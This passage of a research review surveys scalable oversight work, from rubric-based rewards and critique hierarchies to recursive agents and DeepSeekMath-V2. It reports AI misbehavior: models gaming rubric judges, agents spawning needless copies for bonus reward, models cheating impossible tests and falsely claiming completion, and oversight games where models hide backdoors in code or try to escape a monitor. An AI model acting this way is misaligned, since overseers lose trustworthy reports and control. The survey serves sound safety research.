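because it has far more failed leaves that can turn into false passes. The real judge's errors may be distributed differently. Comparisons between agents suffer less, since such errors raise all low scores, but they also shrink the differences. Starace and colleagues expect judges to improve, and point out that a more reliable judge would need a less finely divided tree.

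Starace and colleagues designed the trees so that a submission that satisfies all the children of a node also satisfies the node itself. This is what Leike and colleagues meant by an exhaustive breakdown. Replication suits this approach unusually well, because the original paper states its results and one of its authors can say which ones matter. Even so, Starace and colleagues write that they cannot rule out loopholes. In 10 of 646 runs, an agent used websites that the rules prohibited. The researchers found these violations with a separate program that searched the agents' logs, followed by a manual review.

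### From grading to training

HealthBench, also from 2025, uses rubrics to test how models handle medical conversations. Its developers worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations with criteria for judging the replies, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Rubrics can also provide a training reward. This is attractive for questions with no single correct answer, where a program cannot calculate a verifiable reward by comparing the reply with a known solution.

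*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) split the grading of answers into criteria for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, was then trained to answer the questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging its answers. In one version, GPT-4o-mini scored each criterion separately, and the scores were combined in a weighted average. In another, it read the whole list and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

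The second version worked best. It produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with training on ratings by a judge that had no rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than lists written for each question. Judging the criteria one by one was also less effective, so the benefit seems to come largely from telling the judge what to look for in a particular answer.

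Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on HealthBench's own questions and tested them on 1,000 conversations they had held back. All three rubric-based rewards used the single overall rating:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
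| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

When models had a reference answer, they wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. Rubrics they wrote without one were only about as useful as giving the judge the reference answer and no rubric.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the trained models on HealthBench, so some of the 31% could come from answers that suited this particular judge. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement, because those questions have known answers.

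People contributed reference answers and some of the criteria, but they did not judge the model's outputs during training. Rubric rewards therefore fail the second condition for full recursion, which is that help should inform a human judgment. They still split up the evaluation, but a model judge gives the verdict.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

A model can earn a high rubric score without giving a good answer, either because the judge wrongly decides that the answer meets a criterion or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2025 study. The training judges were GPT-4o-mini, which the earlier study had also used, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate.

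Every 25 training steps, they looked for criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. They then had three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, check the same answers against those criteria. They counted a new mark as false only if all three models rejected it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of false credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress was not real. With the more accurate judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving when training ended.

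The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In about a third of the mistakes, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted just one. For example, an answer might have to name a drug and its maximum dose but give only the name. The judges also gave credit for points that an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Splitting criteria further would probably prevent some of these mistakes, but it would not stop a judge from reading answers too generously.

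### What the rubric leaves out

A more accurate judge can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. In the medical experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare the trained model's answers with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

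The researchers think the explanation lies in the kinds of criteria rubrics usually contain. In the collections they studied, 90.2% of the total weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to check whether a statement is true or whether something undesirable is absent. Listing what an answer about chest pain should mention is much easier than listing every false or irrelevant thing it might add. The trained model's answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's human-written rubrics were less one-sided, with 76.1% of the weight on content that should be present.

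This result fits Leike and colleagues' warning about incomplete decompositions. The evidence is not conclusive, because all the verdicts came from models, each setup had one training run, and the link between the missing criteria and the decline is a correlation. The loss in overall quality also varied. In science, it was only 0.31 points with the stronger training judge, compared with 1.65 with the weaker one.

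Averaging can favor the worse answer even when the rubric is complete. Suppose a rubric for the chest-pain question has one essential criterion, telling the person to call an ambulance, plus two important and three optional ones. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, the maximum score is 3.3. An answer that mentions the ambulance and meets one important criterion scores 1.7/3.3, or 52%. An answer that leaves out the ambulance but meets all the other criteria scores 2.3/3.3, or 70%, so training favors it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) analyzes this problem and discusses rewards for groups of criteria that an answer must meet in full. This is closer to Ought's rule that every step of an argument must pass, and it has the same drawback, since longer groups reject more good answers.

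Other proposals from 2026 change the rubric itself:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. This cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. It also rewards a model both for covering the required content and for supporting what it says, which brings back some of the checking that FActScore does.
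- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training begins.

The last two resemble the 2018 idea of having agents look for gaps in a breakdown, except that in the 2018 version people would have decided whether an objection was right.

### Original research

Leike's examples of evaluations to split up include judging a research paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide some evidence on how well models handle such evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

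The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and its experiments used character traits that seemed hand-picked. The other was supposed to find a way to detect when new data differ from a model's usual data. After a few methods failed, the agent concluded that no such method would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Another run on this question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

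The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One AI reviewer objected to the hand-picked traits, and another objected that six failed statistics did not show that nothing could work. But these comments appeared among many minor ones, and the agents gave every comment similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again with a different approach.

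This failure differs from those in rubric training. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents usually abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The important flaws were on the list, but nobody had worked out which were fatal. With a fixed-weight rubric, someone would have had to decide that before knowing what the agent would do.

The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. It is also unclear whether the agents' own AI review system could recognize a good paper, since it rejected every draft and both papers were poor.

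## Attempts at more than one level, 2025 and 2026

Claim checkers and rubrics add at most one level of help to the evaluation of a piece of work. Since 2025, a few projects have studied evaluation with several levels. Most leave out part of the 2018 proposal, usually either the training or the human judge.

### Judging a critique of a critique

Leike and colleagues assumed that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) extend this assumption to critiques. (This Wen did not write the 2024 study of students judging programs.) A critique is also a piece of work, so judging it should be easier than writing it, and judging that judgment should be easier still. Someone who cannot check a long proof unaided might be able to check a critique of it, because the critique identifies the steps that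 matter.

They use the word "critique" more broadly than Saunders and colleagues did. A first-level critic compares two worked answers to a multiple-choice question and gives their own answer. A second-level critic sees the same two answers plus two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic also sees two second-level critiques. Critics at any level can reject all the answers and critiques they are shown.

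In the first experiment, people did all the work. The 32 participants were graduates, most with experience in labeling data. They had up to 20 minutes per question at each level, and there were 64 questions per subject. Two subjects went up to the third level:

| | Answering alone | First-level critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: accuracy | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
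| English: confidence (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| English: minutes | 18.4 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Mathematics: confidence (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics: minutes | 14.6 | 14.6 | 15.5 | 14.1 |

Accuracy and confidence rose with each level, and people took about the same time or less, although they had more to read. Accuracy also rose up to the second level in the other three subjects, Chinese reading, visual puzzles and civil-service exam questions.

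But the minutes in the table cover only the last person's work. A third-level verdict draws on seven contributions: two answers, two critiques, two second-level critiques and the verdict itself. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with a majority vote among lower-level judgments that took about the same total effort. Second-level critics beat a vote among first-level critics by 4.0 points in mathematics, 2.6 on the puzzles, 1.0 on the civil-service questions and 0.2 in English, and did no better in Chinese. One question out of 64 is worth about 1.6 points, so the largest of these gains is two or three questions. Third-level critics beat the best lower-level vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics. Most of the improvement in the table therefore seems to come from pooling several people's work, which a vote also does.

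The second experiment is closer to recursive reward modeling. The same participants judged the output of Qwen2.5 in two sizes. The mathematics and English questions were harder than before, and both models answered them better than the participants did. The model wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person gave the final verdict. The table shows how often that verdict was correct:

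| Questions and model | No help | Shown two answers | Also shown critiques | Also shown second-level critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, 7 billion parameters | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, 72 billion parameters | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Seeing the model's answers produced the largest gain. Critiques of those answers helped in three of the four cases, but in those three, accuracy fell when people also saw second-level critiques. If each figure again covers 64 questions, the drops amount to one to three questions each and may be noise. Even so, the results don't support the idea that judging keeps getting easier.

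People usually did better than the model output they saw, by up to 8.6 points, so they were not simply copying it. At the last level the margin was at most 3.9 points, and in one case people did slightly worse than the critiques. Their confidence was of little use for detecting drops in accuracy. On the smaller model's English answers, accuracy fell by three points between the last two columns while average confidence stayed at 3.8.

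When models did the judging too, further levels mostly failed to improve on the first answer. Results from a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 partly explain why. Given two right answers, it gave the right answer 98% of the time, and given two wrong ones, only 1% of the time. When only one was right, it was correct in 56% of cases at the first level and 52% at the third. The higher levels therefore passed on whatever the lower ones agreed about and did little to settle disagreements. This model is small and now old, so a current one might do better.

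Wen and colleagues did not train any model. Their second experiment meets the condition that help informs a human judgment, and they tested only whether that judgment improved.

### A chain of overseers

A hierarchy of helpers also needs each model to be trustworthy enough to help oversee the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely oversight is to succeed at every step of such a chain. In what the paper calls nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees an even stronger one.

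They treat each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent who tries to escape oversight, and give both players Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A player's rating in the game depends on its general ability. In the model, the rating stays flat until the player is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly, and levels off once more ability no longer improves play, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe.

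Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, as they did for the warnings passed up a hierarchy in the 2018 discussion of errors. What is new here is that the length of the chain changes the difficulty of each step. Suppose the final target is $g$ rating points more capable than the first overseer, and $n$ equal steps cover the distance. Suppose also that an overseer has a head start of $a$ points against an equally capable opponent, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating in the game. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

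$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(g/n - a)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

Here is an invented chain with $g = 800$ and $a = 400$:

| Number of steps | Ability gap at each step | Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them to get right. Four steps work best in this example, but even then the chain fails two times out of three.

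Extra steps help only because the overseer starts with an advantage. Without one ($a = 0$), the chance of success is 1.0% with one step, 0.8% with two and 0.3% with four, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best. When the overseer's advantage is overwhelming, the best number of steps approaches $g \ln(10)/400$, or about one step for every 174 points of $g$.

To find out what the ratings look like in practice, they had language models play four games:

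- In **Mafia**, five villagers try to identify and vote out a secret killer.
- In **debate**, the judge picks a winner after three rounds.
- In **Backdoor Code**, one model hides harmful behavior in a program and another looks for it.
- In **Wargames**, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides the outcome.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measures a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For a target model rated 400 points above the first overseer, it estimates that the best chain of overseers would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

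The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge. This pattern held on three of the four question sets, though each set had only 20 questions. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, so the best number of steps was at most two. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect.

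These predictions are for chains that nobody built. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, instructed the models to be deceptive, and trained none of them. The models they list have Chatbot Arena scores from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of 274 points, so predictions for a gap of 400 points extend the fitted lines beyond anything they tested.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors better or worse. This dependence seems hard to avoid in recursive reward modeling, because a model can pass one round of oversight with a small flaw that its judges missed, and then be worse at noticing the same flaw in its successor.

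### Agents that split up their own work

Researchers have trained models over several levels, but mainly to divide the work itself rather than its evaluation, so these projects are closer to iterated amplification. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train a single model that can hand part of its task to a new copy of itself. The copy can do the same, so one run produces a tree of agents with the same trained parameters.

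Each agent in the tree earns its own reward. If $s$ is the success score for its task, between 0 and 1, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score of the copies it launched directly,

$$R = s + \lambda\,\bar{s}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, an agent that succeeds along with two of its three copies receives a reward of $1 + 0.4 \times 2/3$, or about 1.27. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a bonus based on the number of successful copies. Under that rule, the same agent would receive 1.8, and one that delegated ten trivial subtasks would receive 5. With this bonus, the model learned to launch many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate fell sharply after about 40 training steps. On two of the three benchmarks, they needed no bonus because the untrained model already delegated enough.

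The main benchmark is a crafting game with made-up recipes, in which making one item first requires making others. A program can check every subtask. The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was trained on medium tasks with at most six levels of delegation below the first agent. In tests with a limit of twelve levels, it solved 88% of the hard tasks, compared with 20% for a model trained to work alone, whose context window was large enough for any task.

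Scoring the subtasks separately also helped. After a shorter training run on the medium tasks, the model solved 89% of test problems, compared with 79% when every copy received the first agent's reward.

For the other two benchmarks, GPT-5-mini judged the subtasks. On 50 test questions that required a chain of web searches, delegation raised the success rate from 24% to 40%, but took 18 times as long on the questions both versions solved. On very long Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, the average score rose from 0.20 to 0.32, and nearly all the successful runs used just one level of copies. More levels helped only where the task itself had several layers.

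### Rubrics written before the work begins

A pass-or-fail verdict on each subtask doesn't distinguish good work from barely adequate work, and it is expensive if another model has to give it. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, have the agent grade its own subtasks instead:

1. Before handing over a subtask, the agent writes a short rubric for it, with a weight for each criterion.
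2. A copy of the agent does the subtask and can delegate parts of it in turn.
3. The same model, in a separate run, scores the result against the rubric. Unfinished work scores zero.
4. A program checks whether the whole task succeeded, and this determines the first agent's reward.

The rubric is fixed before the copy starts, so the agent cannot adapt the criteria to the result, but it could still write criteria that are too easy to meet. Basing the reward for rubrics on the outcome of the whole task would not reliably prevent this, because the same parameters are used to write the rubrics and do the work, and both could drift toward high scores without real improvement.

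Lyu and colleagues therefore train the rubric writing separately. They save the situation at the moment of delegation and run the same subtask eight times. A program or an outside model judge labels each attempt as a success or a failure. For every pair of one success and one failure, with rubric scores $s_+$ and $s_-$, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_+ + s_-).$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, there is no penalty if the success scores 0.9 and the failure 0.5. If the rubric is so lenient that both score 0.9, the penalty is 0.2. Each handover can also earn a reward for useful splitting, equal to the share of the tree's end points that lie under that handover. This reward is given only if the whole task succeeds.

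They tested this with the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and at most three levels of delegation. One benchmark was the crafting game. The other was a kitchen in which several agents prepare dishes and share ingredients and tools, so that one agent's actions can get in another's way. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs:

| How subtasks were rewarded | Crafting | Kitchen |
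|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail verdicts, as in Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| The model's own rubrics, without rubric training | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| The model's own rubrics, with rubric training | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, with the reward for useful splitting | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Untrained rubrics did not help on the kitchen tasks, but training them added nine points. The reward for splitting helped only on these tasks, mostly the hardest ones. During kitchen training, the full method needed about 36,000 calls to the outside judge, compared with 148,000 for the older method, but took almost twice as long.

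In the crafting game, the small model's trained rubrics did slightly better than rubrics that Kimi, a much larger model, both wrote and applied (74.8% against 73.1% success). The 1.7-point difference is only a little larger than the standard deviations between training runs, which were 1.4 and 1.1 points. Training the rubrics with an added reward for spreading the scores apart reduced success to 65.8%; a rubric can separate attempts clearly and still rank them in the wrong order.

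The comparison with the older method may be somewhat unfair. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the older method solved 70% of the hard crafting tasks and their own full method solved 79%. Gandhi and colleagues had reported 88% for the older method, but with a higher limit on delegation and other differences in settings. Nobody has compared the two methods on trees as deep as the ones Gandhi and colleagues allowed.

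The model writes the rubrics, programs or another model produce the labels that train them, and a program decides whether the whole task succeeded. People do none of the judging, so neither of these two projects meets the condition that help informs a human judgment. The method needs a final outcome that a program can check, such as whether the agent has crafted the right item, and a fantasy novel has no such outcome. Lyu and colleagues leave such tasks for future work and concede that a model could learn to game its own grading.

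### Rounds of human judgment with help

A limited search of arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that clearly reports training on assisted human judgments over two or more rounds, though several come close. In *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents retrain their own models using votes from people who compared those models' answers with other models' answers. Each agent receives a single batch of 213 to 276 comparisons. The records contain the question, both answers and the vote, but no critique or other help for the voter. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging with an AI system's help. It suggests training models to imitate the most successful judges, citing the 2018 proposal for the idea that this could improve the feedback for later models, but it does not carry out the training.

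The closest case is *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which aimed to train a model to write rigorous mathematical proofs. Mathematicians scored AI-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and these scores were used to train a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and then grades it. Mathematicians also scored the verifier's reports, and those scores were used to train a second model that checks whether the reported errors exist. The verifier's grades then served as the reward for training the model that writes proofs.

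As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler, and labeling them by hand took longer. The developers therefore ran the verifier several times on each new proof and showed the annotators the problems it had found. The developers used these labels to train the next verifier, which supplied the rewards for the next proof writer.

This could meet all four conditions for full recursion. Human feedback trained the helper, the helper informed human judgments, those judgments trained the next models, and the next round involved proofs that were harder to check. But the paper does not report how many rounds used assisted annotators. If only one did before automation took over, the fourth condition fails. The paper also does not compare annotators with and without help, since the purpose was to save time. Such a comparison would have to account for the effect of practice. Jain and colleagues,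 whose fact-checkers improved during their experiments, suggest building assistance that deliberately teaches raters.

In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the human annotators. The developers had noticed that running the verifier more times caught more errors, and that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, which is close to Wen and colleagues' hypothesis. For each proof, the procedure collects several reports and has a model vote on whether the reported problems are real. If enough of the reports giving the lowest grade are confirmed, the proof receives that grade. If no report reveals a real problem, the proof counts as correct. The procedure discards unclear cases or refers them to experts.

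If one run detects a certain flaw 30% of the time, eight independent runs will detect it at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. But more runs won't help with a kind of flaw the verifier never detects, even one that a person reading the proof might notice. The procedure then labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept the flaw.

The developers say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figures. Experts graded the finished model's best competition proofs, accepting its solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and giving it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The automatic rounds therefore do not seem to have done serious harm on problems of this kind, where experts can still tell whether a proof is correct.

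## Why full recursion was seldom attempted

The table below applies the four conditions to the main projects. A "yes" in the first column means the helper was trained on human feedback for its particular job. General-purpose training doesn't count.

| Case | Human feedback trains the helper | Help informs a human judgment | Assisted judgments train the next model | Further round on a harder task | Justification |
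|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review arguments, 2020 | No | Yes | No | No | People wrote the arguments, and nobody trained a model |
| Physics debates, 2020 | No | Yes | No | No | Human debaters stood in for helper models |
| Book summaries, 2021 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Debatable | Labelers judged summaries of summaries without seeing the book |
| Critiques of summaries, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No | The team left the second step for future work |
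| Automatic claim checking, 2023 | No | No | No | No | Models split the text and gave the verdicts |
| CriticGPT, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI announced plans to use critics in rating but published no result |
| Help for fact-checkers, 2025 | Unclear | Yes | No | No | The researchers only measured the raters' accuracy |
| Rubrics, 2025–2026 | No | No | No | No | A model judge applied the criteria |
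| Critiques of critiques, 2025 | No | Yes | No | No | The researchers trained no model |
| Chains of overseers, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Models played single steps of the chain |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | The developers don't report how many rounds used assisted annotators |
| Commercial code review, 2025–2026 | Unclear | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | No company says it trains the code writer on programmers' assisted decisions |
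| Recursive agents, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Programs and models judged the subtasks |
| Prover-estimator test, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Models gave the verdicts, and training failed |

Only two projects, the book summarizer and DeepSeekMath-V2, are known to have trained a model on judgments made with a helper's output in view. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, states that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production, though companies may have tried more than they published.

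Researchers rarely explain why they stopped short of full recursion, and those who do mostly mention cost or annotators' time. Most of the explanations below are inferences from results and timing, and several could be true at once.

### Errors that grow with depth

The main evidence that accumulated errors discouraged people from attempting full recursion comes from the book project, where training on the upper levels brought no clear benefit. But Wu and colleagues never said that this was why they gave up recursion, and their model was weak by later standards. No later project trained enough levels on human judgments to repeat the test.

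Recursive reward modeling might not need many levels to be useful. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Leike guessed that two or three steps might be enough for the models his team wanted to align, which he set at up to 10,000 times the pre-training compute of a human-level model, or four factors of ten. OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, had suggested that contractors' ability to evaluate answers was two or three factors of ten ahead of their ability to write them. For the harder target, Leike counted on only one or two factors from this advantage and one from a different method, which left one or two for oversight to supply. He called the four factors of ten "a rough educated guess". If that guess is about right, errors can accumulate over only a few levels.

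### Tasks that do not split

Some judgments depend on the whole of a work, as Ought found with film reviews and Kim and colleagues found with novels. Obfuscated arguments are a harder case because they split easily into steps that all look sound, and neither side can find the single flaw.

The difficulty of splitting tasks is only a partial explanation, because recursive reward modeling doesn't require a complete split. A critic that points out one security hole helps the rater even if nobody has listed every question worth asking about the program. Some large tasks also split well, as PaperBench shows with its 8,316 requirements. Yet nobody used PaperBench's trees of requirements to help people judge work and then trained models on those judgments, so something other than the difficulty of splitting must have prevented this.

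### Work that people could still judge

Developers have little reason to build a second level if people can manage with one or none. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike listed typical judgments, such as which of two replies is better or whether a statement is true. He said these were not too hard for now, so a developer could pay people to make them. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) still describes alignment work as done "on easy mode", since researchers can read and understand what models produce.

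People can read an output and still judge it badly. Even with critiques, labelers in 2022 missed more than half of the planted flaws, and CriticGPT later found serious problems in answers that contractors had called flawless. Human judgments on the tasks of the time could therefore have been better, but companies had little pressure to improve them because they could release a useful product without doing so. This is an inference from what companies did, since none has published a calculation showing that more accurate ratings weren't worth the money.

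### Rewards that a program can check

In August 2024, Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calling the reward model "just a vibe check" because it scores what raters tend to like. Karpathy said nobody had convincingly demonstrated large-scale reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain. It is hard to define winning for a task like summarizing an article, whereas a game has a winner.

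Mathematics and programming offer something closer to a win. OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, in September 2024. Two months later Lambert, Morrison and colleagues popularized the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3* (2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek then described its own recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

1. The model writes several solutions to one problem, each with its reasoning.
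2. A program compares the final answer with the known one or, for code, runs a set of tests. It also checks that the reasoning is in the required format.
3. The training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the group's average, as with the code critics trained on test results, and makes the better solutions more likely.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with no human judgments of its reasoning or answers. In a January 2025 paper, the company reported that the model's accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek said it avoided a neural reward model because the policy might exploit it during large-scale training, and because retraining it would take extra computation and complicate the procedure. Both objections would apply to recursive reward modeling, which needs a new reward model at every level.

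DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests when it trained the final version of R1, because no program can check qualities such as whether a letter is tactful. Developers have since extended automatic checks to longer tasks, including repairing whole software projects, and they use model judges with rubrics for many questions without a single correct answer.

Automated tests can also check too little. If the tests for the file-opening program try only one file in "/safedir" and one in "/etc", the insecure version earns the full reward. Someone has to think of the missing test, which is the kind of job the 2018 proposal gave to a helper.

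*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives recent examples of models that cheat when they can't succeed honestly. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. These failures are fairly easy to catch because researchers know the tasks are impossible.

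Some people hope that training on more tasks that a program can check will also improve work that no program can check, but Bowkis and colleagues are skeptical. They attribute models' good writing to human feedback and self-critique on similar writing, which people can judge reliably. The same feedback would be unreliable for research conclusions that experts often get wrong. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on hard tasks without clear criteria for much of 2025 and made little progress. His team's best guess is that the tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that help a model reason don't help with them.

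Verifiable rewards became central to training in late 2024 and 2025, three years after the book project and two after the first critique models. They may be why few people returned to full recursion, but they cannot explain why so few tried it in 2022 and 2023.

### Models in place of the human judge

An earlier change affected the judge. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without asking people which answers were harmful:

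1. The model answers a harmful request. It then criticizes its answer in light of a written principle, such as avoiding help with crime, and rewrites it. Training teaches the model to produce the rewritten answers directly.
2. The resulting model writes two answers to each request. A model judge receives a principle and states which answer fits it better. The probabilities it gives to the two choices become training data for a reward model.
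3. Reinforcement learning against this reward model proceeds as in RLHF.

Bai and colleagues said they wanted AI systems to supervise other AI systems with far fewer human labels, though people still wrote the principles and supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Their method uses critiques and a reward model, like the work that followed the 2018 proposal, but no person sees the critique before the verdict. The method removes the second condition for full recursion by design.

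*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) shows how such comparisons now work. It prompts a judge to compare two responses, explain its reasoning and then name the winner. It also instructs the judge to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names, all of which can bias its choice.

Model judges also score long tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tests 27 such judges on 1,019 recorded runs by agents that operate computers. Each judge receives the full text history of a run but only the last five screenshots, so it must rely on the text for anything shown earlier. Anthropic also uses a model judge to help measure alignment. One model tries to provoke bad behavior in another, for example by posing as someone about to shut it down, and the judge scores the conversation. Leike calls this the company's best measure of alignment, but a very imperfect one.

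A model is preferable to individual raters when it makes fewer mistakes, as in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, and it also costs less. But an accurate judge can still be a poor source of reward. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a reward model's benchmark score is often a poor predictor of how well a model trained against it will do. Tests for a reward model's worst failures predict this better than its average score, presumably because training pushes the model toward outputs that trigger those failures.

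The table's second column has many "no" entries from 2023 onward because those projects used models as judges. This doesn't explain why the critique projects stopped before training, since they kept a human judge. Using a model as the judge also leaves the original problem unsolved, because somebody still has to find out whether the judge is right.

### The cost of knowing whether it worked

Researchers need the correct answers to test whether a helper improves human judgment, but nobody has them for the tasks that matter most. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this called sandwiching. It uses a model that has more knowledge of some subject than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting the experts, who grade the result at the end. If the non-experts'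 method works, it might also work when no expert can grade the answers.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) carried out such an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions on specialist subjects and questions about texts too long to read in the time allowed. They could chat with an unreliable language model, and did substantially better than the model alone or people without it. The researchers intended ordinary chat as a simple baseline and did not train a new model on the assisted answers.

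A second level is much harder to test in this way, because it needs questions that experts can answer but that non-experts with one level of help still get wrong. A rule of thumb shows what that does to the cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

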